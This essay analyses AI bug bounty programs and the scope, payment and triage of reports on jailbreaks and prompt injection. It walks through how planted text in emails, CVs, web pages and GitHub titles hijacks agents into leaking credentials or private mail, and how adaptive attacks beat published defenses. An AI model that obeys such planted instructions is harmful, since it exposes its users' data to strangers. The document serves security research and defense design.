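For their comparison with the AI Incident Database, Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024 and kept those involving 47 companies in their sample. Of these incidents, 26% involved discrimination and toxic content, 25% failures and limitations of AI systems, and 15% misinformation. Privacy breaches, which companies usually accept, made up 11%. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misread them) made up less than 10%, though Amazon, Meta and Microsoft devote considerable attention to them in their policies.

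Theft of an AI model mostly hurts the company that built it. Google says it accepts reports of model theft because a model's design and internal values are often sensitive intellectual property. Accepting them fits Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which a company's bounty depends on its own losses. Accepting reports of system-level flaws fits too, because a leak of customers' data costs the company money as well as hurting the customers, while a false answer may cost the company very little.

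Even so, the incident counts are a poor guide to what companies should pay for. They give an offensive joke the same weight as a leak of a million medical records. A company that defends well against an attack will appear in few incidents of that kind, but the defense is still useful. Famous companies also attract more coverage, and OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions. The data ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the AI agents that OpenAI's program now covers.

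Even if the database were complete, there would be a further problem, because the importance of a harm differs from the value of one more report about it. The museum already knows that its chatbot invents things, so it learns almost nothing from the thousandth report of an invented opening time. But it doesn't know about the leak until someone reports it. A company could care more about false answers than about leaks and still sensibly pay only for reports of leaks.

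Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 papers on attacks against AI, published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half concerned adversarial examples, model extraction or poisoning, which means planting bad examples in a model's training data. Academics are paid mostly through salaries and grants, yet they also concentrated on technical attacks, so bounty rules can't be the only reason that security researchers pay little attention to offensive or false output. But Piao and colleagues acknowledge that work on discrimination and psychological harm tends to appear outside security conferences, so the comparison can't show that researchers as a whole neglect these harms.

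Companies were slow to write rules for the attacks that academics had found. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some companies may have accepted them earlier under general rules. The delay in writing rules was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks.

### Testing the reasons for exclusion

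In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight companies exclude certain AI problems because nobody has demonstrated enough impact, and seven because the model is behaving as expected. Five cite trouble reproducing the results, four call the risk low, and only two say that they cannot patch the problem. GitHub, for instance, accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Google explains its thinking on jailbreaks at greater length in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which looks back on the year after the company began paying for flaws in generative AI.

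Google objects that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. That is true when the jailbreak makes a chatbot talk like a foul-mouthed pirate, but not when it produces weapon instructions. A jailbreak's importance depends on what it lets the user do to others that he couldn't do before. OpenAI comes close to this test when it lists rude language and information easily found with a search engine as examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for. But its public program excludes jailbreaks in general, including those that would give users new ways to harm others.

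The first-reporter rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks in practice. If one user gets a forbidden answer by asking the model to play a pirate and another by asking it to play a smuggler, Google has to decide whether they found the same jailbreak. For conventional bugs, HackerOne can ask whether a single fix resolves both reports. But retraining a model may block one prompt and not the other, and nobody can predict which. If Google paid $500 for each wording, someone could have a chatbot write 1,000 variations and claim $500,000.

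That is a good reason not to pay for every wording, but a company could still pay once for any input that gets a model to answer a fixed set of questions, and then end the offer. Invited programs already work roughly this way. The difficulty is paying per report in an open-ended program, and Google itself planned to use grants to learn how to classify and deduplicate jailbreaks.

Paying for jailbreaks can be worthwhile even if the number of possible jailbreaks is infinite, as Google also suggests it may be, and eliminating them "may be completely infeasible". Google pays up to $250,000 for the worst bugs in the Chrome browser, though nobody knows how many remain. The value of a bounty depends on how much harder the next flaw is to find after the company has dealt with the last one, which companies could measure. Conventional programs do seem to use up their easy bugs, since older programs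 receive fewer reports. If training against one jailbreak makes the next ten harder to find, paying for it is worthwhile however many remain, but the company gets very little for its money if the next one is just as easy to find.

OpenAI says it keeps model behavior out of its security bounty because such problems lack a discrete fix. Google's history suggests that this isn't enough to rule out a bounty. Its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that abuse risks are often inherent to a product's features, so Google would usually rather add protections against large-scale exploitation than disable the feature. Piao and colleagues quote the phrase about inherent risks as an example of why content problems are excluded, but Google used it to introduce a program that paid for reports of abuse risks. Google (2025) reported that the program paid over $290,000 for more than 250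 valid bugs in 2024.

A report can also be useful without leading to a complete fix. In the first year, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, close to the rate for its bounties in general. The rules excluded jailbreaks, so the AI figure shows only that Google can act on the AI flaws it accepts.

Per-bug rewards sometimes lead to design changes as well. Google said that lessons from multiple reports prompted significant architectural changes in several of its cloud products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. These were ordinary cloud services, and Google gave no details, but the changes are a counterexample to the claim that bounties only produce small repairs.

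### Where Google and OpenAI draw the line

Google's separate AI program, announced on October 6, 2025, covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. It has two security categories and six abuse categories. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has looser categories and relies more on judgment.

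| Finding | Google's AI program | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text makes a victim's assistant take a harmful action or leak private data | In | In, if it works at least 50% of the time |
| User's own instructions override the assistant's rules (direct prompt injection) | Out | Not listed; case by case if it leads to harm |
| Jailbreak | Out; report through the product | Out; occasional private campaigns |
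| Theft of the company's secrets | Theft of model parameters in | Proprietary information in, including information about the model's reasoning |
| Abuse of the service itself | Unauthorized use of features and persistent denial of service in | Evading bans and anti-automation controls in |

Google pays for prompt injections that reach a victim and cause a listed harm, but not for those that only change what the model tells the person who typed them. Press reports that appear to contradict one another on this point are therefore each partly right. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described prompt injections as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, which are cases where a model's behavior departs from what its developers intended. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injections among the flaws covered.

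If the hidden line in the gardening page makes the assistant finish with a limerick, Google pays the researcher nothing. If the line makes the assistant send the user's private email to a stranger, the researcher may earn up to $15,000 for a leak of sensitive data. If it makes the assistant change the user's account, she may earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gmail, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the total to $30,000. Google also pays for lasting manipulation of a user's AI environment, for example through a calendar invitation that makes the assistant do things the user didn't intend.

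The limerick and the stolen email come from the same weakness, so an engineer would learn much the same thing about the assistant's design from either one. Google's rule encourages the researcher to keep working until she can demonstrate a theft. That extra work has some value because it shows whether other safeguards would have stopped the theft. However, a researcher who understands the weakness but can't build a convincing theft earns no bounty, even if her finding would do more to improve the design.

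Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback tools inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that these tools record details such as the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need before they can retrain a model. Such details do matter, because Google had found that even a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough to reproduce a problem. But the need for them doesn't explain why the reporter shouldn't earn a bounty, since Google could attach the same details to a bounty claim filed from inside the product.

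OpenAI's rules are more flexible. It may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This allows rewards for some flaws the categories didn't anticipate, but the second condition again requires a discrete fix. A researcher who finds a dangerous model behavior with no obvious way to remove it still can't count on being paid.

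### Flaws that work only some of the time

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. When Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw "just happens about once every hundred times". OpenAI addresses this problem for hijacked agents with the 50% rule.

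Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks an assistant 8% of the time, far below OpenAI's threshold. If the tries are independent, the chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. An attacker who can try 50 times therefore has about a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same calculation shows why the company wants a threshold. The last column below gives the number of tries a triager needs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

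| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 8% | 98.5% | 36 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |

A triager who tries the 8% attack five times will miss it about two times in three. Rare successes also make it harder to confirm a repair. Six failures in a row are strong evidence that engineers have stopped an attack that used to work half the time, but it takes about 50 to be equally confident about the 8% attack. The extra runs hardly matter if each takes a few seconds and a script can judge the result. If the agent has to spend twenty minutes booking a trip, 50 runs take most of a day of computing time.

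The 98.5% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and in real attacks they may not be. For example, the hidden instruction might always work on the 8% of users who have a certain setting switched on and never on anyone else. Fifty attempts on one random user would then have only an 8% chance of succeeding, but an attacker who put the same text in front of 10,000 users would still hijack about 800 of them. Expected harm therefore depends on the success rate, the number of people the attack can reach and what it does to each of them. The 50% rule covers only the success rate, yet an attack that works 8% of the time on an email service with millions of users could easily do more damage than one that works 60% of the time on a product few people use.

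*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold "far too high" and argues that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That argument is strong for jailbreaks, which a person can retry indefinitely in their own session, but jailbreaks are out of scope whatever their success rate. OpenAI's rule applies to hijacked agents, where the attacker may get only a few chances before the victim notices. The better argument against the rule is that many attackers can reach thousands of victims with one page.

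The 50% threshold may also be less strict than it looks. The post quotes program rules that accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. This standard is more sensible, because the researcher could submit a record of 50 runs and save the triager the work. But a researcher who has read only the 50% figure in OpenAI's announcement may never submit an attack that works 8% of the time. The announcement also doesn't specify how many runs are needed to establish a 50% rate. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs.

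### What the programs have paid

The June 2026 post also reported that OpenAI's program had rewarded six vulnerabilities in total, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The rules may be so narrow that hardly anything qualifies, or the rewards so small that few people look.

The post instead considers it most likely that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It also raises the possibilities that few researchers know about the program or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money, but says there is no way to tell because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why. The post dates the program's start to July 2025, while OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six payments may represent almost a year of reports or about three months. The post also concedes that these bounties may make a negligible difference, and suggests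 that the companies study this themselves.

Google publishes far more, though its figures cover overlapping periods.

| Period | What the figure covers | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to October 2024 | Generative AI flaws, first year | Over $50,000 |
| 2023 to October 6, 2025 | AI flaws since Google began paying for them | Over $430,000 |
| April 2025 | Invited AI hacking event in Tokyo | Over $400,000 |
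| October to December 2025 | The separate AI program | $390,000 or $350,000 |
| Calendar year 2025 | All AI flaws | $890,000 |
| Calendar year 2025 | All Google bounties | $17.1 million |

The annual totals and the $390,000 come from heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the new program. The figures don't quite fit together, because if Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new program, it paid about $500,000 earlier in the year. That is more than the $430,000 it reported for the whole period since 2023. Some payments may have arrived late, or Google may have changed what it counts as an AI flaw.

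AI flaws earned about 5% of Google's bounty money in 2025, compared with 22% for Chrome and 21% for cloud services. In the first year, they earned about 0.4% as much as Google paid for all flaws in 2024, so their share has grown quickly. Their smaller share doesn't show that Google neglects AI flaws, because Chrome's bounty is much older and pays up to $250,000 for a single attack, compared with at most $30,000 in the AI program. The $890,000 paid for AI flaws also excludes Google's spending on its own staff and outside testers.

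The standing offer did not attract all of that money either. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the Tokyo event, which was open only to invited researchers, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the annual total includes that event, it made up about 45% of what Google paid for AI flaws in 2025, and all other AI rewards before October came to only about $100,000. The new program then paid about four times that amount in three months. Clearer rules may have helped, but some of the new program's total may have come from an invited event in Mexico City that October, which included AI among its targets and paid $566,000 in rewards.

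## Why prompt injection fits a per-bug reward badly

Google and OpenAI pay for reports of prompt injections that harm a victim. Unlike the leak of numbered conversations, though, a reported injection often leads only to a filter against that one injection, because the underlying weakness comes from how language models process text.

### Why a model can't separate orders from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that is nearly 30 years old. Many websites store their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website has a search box for authors, and a badly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, perhaps to list every member's home address.

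SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterized query. In a search for an author, for example, the program sends the database a command with a blank for the name and supplies the name separately. The database never treats the contents of the blank as part of the command, so if a visitor types SQL, however it is worded, the database only searches for an author by that name.

Language models have no equivalent of the blank. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiting tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The developer writes an instruction to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the program adds the candidate's CV below it. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it works with, and predicts which token is most likely to come next. If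 the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the reader to approve it, that line is part of the same sequence. Nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between the developer's instruction and the CV.

Developers can make the boundary easier to learn by putting markers around the CV or training the model to give their own instructions priority. Both methods lower the chance that the hidden line works. They stop most wordings, but they can't stop every wording as a parameterized query does, because the markers are also tokens and the training only changes probabilities.

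Better models could probably learn to resist ordinary prompt injection attempts, and models have improved. People, like models, take in instructions and information through the same channel, yet few recruiters would approve a candidate because the CV told them to. However, an attacker can keep trying until an unusual wording works, and sensible people still fall for scams.

David C recommends treating the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises making attacks less likely and less damaging, and perhaps not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

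The developers mostly agree. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in agent, compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI hopes instead to make attacks steadily more expensive to carry out. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model, like many of its peers, is susceptible to adaptive injection attacks. These admissions may conveniently lower customers' expectations, but they are also awkward for companies that want people to trust agents with their email and money.

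### How defenses fare against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defense and changes the attack until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections this way. Most of the defenses had stopped almost every attack in their originally published tests, but adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

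Two of the defenses use prompts that mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with injections planted in them, a fixed list of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

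Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score. Many criminals have neither, so the results show that determined attackers can beat these defenses but don't show that casual ones will. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. This is a reason to keep paying outsiders to attack AI systems, regardless of which payment method is best.

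*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 commercial models. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

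These rates look much lower than 90% partly because Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including failed drafts, while Nasr and colleagues counted how many tasks an attacker could eventually break. A 0.5% rate means about one attempt in 200 works. The competition also made attacks easier than they usually are in practice, since participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Companies have since released newer models.

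Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with attempts. If participants had been using up a limited stock of injections, successes would have become rarer, but there was no sign of this after 8,648 of them. The competition collected attacks without fixing the models against them, so this result can't show how much harder the next injection would be to find if a company trained its model on each injection found.

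Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that gets closer to that question. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The team then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks.

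The copy trained on more injections did worse. In its worst test, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample was small, and the team had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more injections but not much more variety.

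A bounty program could similarly pay for the same trick many times. To discourage repetition, the researchers gave their attack tool an extra reward whenever it succeeded with a new technique. They also trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. After that, attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on no more than 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Examples of an attack can therefore strengthen a model if they are varied enough, and a bounty program could encourage variety by paying much more for a new technique than for a new wording.

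### The email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can read a user's email, answer questions about it and send messages. A researcher named Ana sends her own test account an email with a hidden request to forward the ten latest messages to another address. When she asks the assistant to summarize her inbox, it forwards them. The company pays her $5,000 and adds a filter that blocks requests like hers.

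Ben makes the same request in French, and it gets past the filter. The company pays him $5,000 and updates the filter. Carla then hides the request in an attached invoice and earns $5,000 too. A month later, a thief finds a wording that none of the three had tried and sends it to thousands of customers.

SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation* describes a similar case. The AI agent Manus flagged a hidden prompt in an email, but stopped flagging it when researchers at Salt Labs disguised the text. Meta patched that flaw through its bounty program.

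In the invented case, every step of the process worked as intended. The reports were valid and reproducible, and none looked like a duplicate because each got past the filter in place at the time. The company spent $15,000 and knows of three more wordings to block, but the assistant can still forward a customer's mail to a stranger.

An engineer at the company now looks at the design. Stealing mail this way requires an assistant that can see private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. If the assistant can't do all three in the same session, the whole group of attacks fails, whatever language they are written in. For example, once the assistant has opened a stranger's email, ordinary code could disable sending until the user starts a new session. The code doesn't interpret the email, so no wording in it can get around the rule.

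The table shows which parts of this story a bounty could have paid for.

| Contribution | Can a triager reproduce it? | Would a typical bounty pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The injections from Ana, Ben and Carla | Yes | Yes, three times |
| A memo explaining that the assistant combines private data, strangers' text and sending | Only through an injection like Ana's | Probably not, if the company already knows |
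| The redesign | No, because it is a change to the product | No |
| A way to send mail despite the redesign | Yes | Yes |

The redesign is worth much more than any of the injections. If 20 more people would otherwise have reported injections at $5,000 each, it saves $100,000 in rewards, not counting the harm from any stolen mail. Yet Ana has little reason to recommend it, because she can earn another $5,000 if the company keeps adding filters, and a redesign would end that income.

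The company could have offered Ana a large reward for showing that a stranger's email can trigger sending, announced that it would pay for this only once, and then made the redesign. It would have paid for one good demonstration instead of three similar ones. But it would have had to decide in advance to treat the weakness as a single flaw and be willing to change the product. Otherwise, it would have been refusing to pay Ben and Carla for attacks that still worked.

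A bounty becomes more useful again after the redesign. Suppose a researcher finds that the assistant can still send mail through its calendar invitations. Like the missing check on the numbered conversations, this is a gap in a definite rule that engineers can close.

### What the design defenses cost

The NCSC post identifies work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model handles the untrusted text and has no access to tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

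Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize today's mail and send the summary to his colleague Dana. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the mail, have it summarized and send the summary to Dana. The quarantined model then reads the mail. If the mail contains a hidden instruction to send ten messages to a stranger, that model cannot add the step, because a separate program, the interpreter, carries out only the plan.

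The hidden line could still corrupt the data the plan uses. If the user had asked the assistant to find Dana's address in his inbox, a stranger could try to supply a false one. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the action based on those labels. A policy could refuse to send private mail to an address that came from a stranger's message.

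According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". The result is promising, but a benchmark can't measure every function a customer might lose. Someone has to write the policies, and an overly strict one will block legitimate work. The design also works badly for some requests. If the user says "do whatever Dana asks in her email", the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't supposed to read.

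A simpler rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, lowers an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger can't read the user's inbox or send mail in the user's name, so an assistant processing the stranger's email can't either. This makes the assistant less convenient. It can summarize a customer's complaint, but it can't look up the customer's order and send a reply without help.

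Some companies ask the user to approve risky actions instead. OpenAI's browser agent is designed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In one OpenAI demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. A person who looked at a confirmation screen would probably have caught that. One wrong digit in a bank account number is much harder to notice, particularly for someone who has already approved 30 harmless requests that day.

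In September 2026, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw in Muse, Meta's agent for shopping and email, that could have exposed a user's emails and files. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bounty. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the user first had to ask Muse to process a malicious web page and then click "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings more prominent. This may help, but the defense still depends on the user's attention.

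Filters that block attacks can also keep an agent from finishing the user's task. PromptGuard, a detector, discards any email or document it flags, along with whatever information the agent needed from it. Under one attack in the study that Help Net Security described, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16% of the time. The team's own retrained model completed 65% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, slightly more than the 62% it completed before retraining. These figures come from different conditions, so they don't show which method is better.

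Researchers can't submit any of these defenses as a bug report, because a report describes a condition that a triager can confirm, and a redesign requires the company to decide which features it is willing to lose. An outsider can suggest lowering the assistant's privileges but doesn't know how many customers rely on automatic replies or what it would cost to rebuild them. Testing the change may take months. A bounty program also has no sensible way to decide who was first with an idea that the NCSC has already published.

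### Are injections flaws or demonstrations?

The security researcher Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that companies shouldn't treat individual injections as vulnerabilities. An agent that can do something for its user can also do it for an attacker who takes control, and companies accept this risk in exchange for a more powerful product. A successful injection is a consequence of that choice. If a company blocks one prompt and calls the problem fixed, its customers may believe they are safer than they are.

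Bargury compares prompt injections to malware. Nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows, because a general-purpose operating system will always be able to run harmful programs. Researchers instead share samples so that everyone can defend against them. He still sees a role for private reports, but says they should be about an agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt.

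Joseph Thacker, who hunts bugs in AI products, also thinks the architecture matters most, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about rewards. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he describes an injection as a way to deliver an attack. The vulnerability is usually whatever the application lets the injection do, and a developer can often fix that.

His example is also an email assistant. In one attack, the assistant's reply contains an image that the user's browser loads from the attacker's website, with private data in the image's web address. In another, the assistant emails the data to the attacker. In a third, it visits a web page and leaks the data in the request. Developers can restrict where images come from, require approval for outgoing mail, and allow the assistant to visit only addresses the user has supplied, but each fix closes only one of the three leaks.

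Thacker complains that some programs close such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, which costs hunters money and leaves developers with the wrong priorities. Under HackerOne's single-fix rule, his three leaks aren't duplicates, because no one fix on his list closes them all, so a program that groups reports by technique pays too little for them. By the same rule, Ana, Ben and Carla found only one flaw, because requiring approval for outgoing mail would have stopped all their attacks. A program that groups reports by wording would therefore pay them too much.

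The answer also depends on which fix the company is willing to make. If it prevents the assistant from contacting anyone after reading a stranger's text, that one change fixes all three of Thacker's leaks, and the company could fairly call them duplicates. Otherwise, it has three separate leaks to close and should pay for each.

His reports are also useful for the redesign. The engineer in my example thought only about sending messages, but data can also leave through an image or a web request. If she had disabled only the send button, the thief could have used either of those. A company can learn from reports of individual leaks where its limits have to apply, which makes them more valuable than Bargury suggests.

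Bargury's argument is stronger for general-purpose agents. Thacker's fixes work well for an email assistant because it can send data out in only a few ways. An agent that controls a web browser can fill in any form on any site, and asking the user to approve every click would defeat its purpose. Thacker says his argument covers only about 95% of cases, apparently a rough personal estimate. His exception is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker could plant text in the logs that stops it from raising one, and no limit on its outgoing messages would help.

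Bounty programs mostly avoid the dispute by paying according to impact. Meta pays "based on maximum security impact found internally". Its *Payout guidelines* set a maximum for each kind of flaw, with deductions for anything that makes an attack harder. Microsoft offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, depending on severity, impact and the quality of the report.

The case for this approach is the same as for classifying flaws by outcome, and the company avoids paying for every prompt injection with a trivial effect. Researchers also have to do less under Meta's rule than under Google's. If Meta's staff work out the worst an attacker could do, a researcher doesn't have to demonstrate a convincing theft to earn the full reward, though her report must still be good enough for Meta to investigate.

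But paying by impact doesn't solve the problem of repetition. Ana, Ben and Carla each demonstrated the same theft, so each deserved the same reward, even though a thief could still find another injection.

### Do reports ever change a design?

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes how three coding agents could be hijacked through GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Aonan Guan worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University on two of the three. All three agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and can run commands on a machine that holds secret credentials. Guan planted instructions in that text, and the agents published the credentials where an attacker could collect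 them.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports the same payments and adds that none of the companies issued a CVE entry or a public security advisory.

Anthropic told Guan that its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command he had used to read the credentials and added security advice to the documentation. According to Guan, other commands could still read them. His report recommends that developers list the few commands an agent needs and refuse all others. Anthropic chose a narrower fix, as critics of per-bug rewards predict.

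The reward alone can't explain that choice, though. The Register also describes a team that reported a flaw in the architecture, as Bargury recommends. The flaw was in the design of the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to other software. The team asked Anthropic several times to change the protocol itself, but Anthropic declined, saying it was working as intended. Researchers had by then obtained ten CVE entries, all high or critical, for individual tools that use the protocol.

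Meta paid $90,000 to a researcher whose web page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to take actions it should have blocked. That is 900 times what Anthropic paid Guan, perhaps because Muse is a consumer product with millions of downloads. But the response Meta described was another filter, which, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, detects the original attack and 100 variations of it. Meta published no independent check of the filter and no figure for how often it blocks harmless text. One hundred variations is also few compared with the thousands an attacker can generate.

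Another report to the same program did change a design. A researcher found that an authentication check accepted any request that appeared to come from inside Meta's system, even after a migration let outsiders send such requests. The researcher could read conversations and access tokens on test machines, and earned $300,000. Meta shut down the service, fixed the bug, and stopped assuming that local requests were trustworthy, which removed the cause of a whole class of flaws.

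So paying for individual flaws sometimes leads to structural change, and Google's changes to its cloud products are further evidence of this. But Meta's $300,000 flaw was a conventional one, and Meta fixed it about four months before Muse's launch, when changing the system would not have inconvenienced any customers. For prompt injection, the closest example here is Meta's decision to make its warnings clearer, which changes the product but not what the agent can do.

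The Copilot case suggests that a report about an injection is most likely to get a serious response when it shows a flaw in a specific safeguard. GitHub had added three safeguards around the agent: one to keep credentials away from its commands, one to scan its output for secrets and one to limit its network connections. Guan got past all three. GitHub first closed his report, saying that the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. He then used GitHub's own code to show that the company had built the first safeguard to prevent this leak, and that it protected some of the running programs but not others. GitHub reopened the report, paid him and said it was exploring further restrictions. It also called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", so it had known about the weakness before it paid anyone to demonstrate it.

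## What researchers do when their finding is out of scope

Guan earned $1,937 for his three reports, but a researcher whose finding is out of scope earns nothing. She can publish it, report it anyway, keep it to herself, or look for bugs outside AI. Critics say exclusions push researchers either to publish too early, so attackers learn of a flaw before the company can act, or to leave, so the field loses skilled people.

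Lack of pay is only one reason a researcher might do any of these things. She may not know where to send a report, or the company may demand a secrecy agreement she won't sign. She may fear losing her account or ending up in court. Or the company may accept her report and never fix the flaw. Each problem needs a different remedy, and paying for more kinds of flaw won't help if nobody at the company reads the reports.

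### Publishing

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, spent much of 2025 attacking AI agents, mostly ones that write code. He reported his findings to the companies, and in August published one almost every day. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which cover 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger reports that many companies fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored him for months, and a few stopped replying.

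Rehberger waited longest for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. An attacker could plant text that made it send out the user's GitHub access token, which gives access to the user's code. According to the timeline in Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* (2025), he reported this privately on March 13. Nobody replied, so on March 30 he opened a public ticket saying that nobody was checking security reports, and someone promised to look. He asked again in June and July and got no answer. He published on August 9, and the developers replied that day.

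He gives similar timelines in three 2025 Embrace the Red posts about coding agents: *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, *Cline* and *Hijacking Windsurf*.

| Product | Posts | Reported in 2025 | Wait before publication | Company's response by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 2 | March 13 | 148 days for the first post | Promised to look, then stopped replying |
| Devin | 2 | April 6 | More than 120 days | Acknowledged the report, then stopped replying |
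| Cline | 1 | May 29 | More than 90 days | Closed a ticket about unread reports |
| Windsurf | 3 | May 30 | About three months | Acknowledged the report, then stopped replying |

Rehberger doesn't give a total for the flaws that companies left unfixed, so the eight posts here are a minimum count. Some other cases are unclear. He told Google about several leaks in its coding agent Jules on May 21, and by August, as far as he could tell, Google had fixed only some of them.

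Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reviewed the first 15 posts in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). He suggests that companies mostly ignored flaws when fixing them would have made their tools much less useful, and he calls some of the systems "simply insecure as designed". That explanation fits Devin, which is built to run commands without supervision, but not the leaks through images, which a company can stop by refusing to load images from unknown sites. According to Willison, GitHub had done this for Copilot's chat by June 2024.

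So at least some of the ignored flaws had a specific fix, and the companies had a way to receive reports. In Cline's case, nobody seemed to be reading them. Rehberger waited 35 days and then opened a public ticket to point this out. Cline closed it the same day and never discussed the flaw. His series is therefore strong evidence that slow or absent fixes lead researchers to publish, but weak evidence that scope exclusions do.

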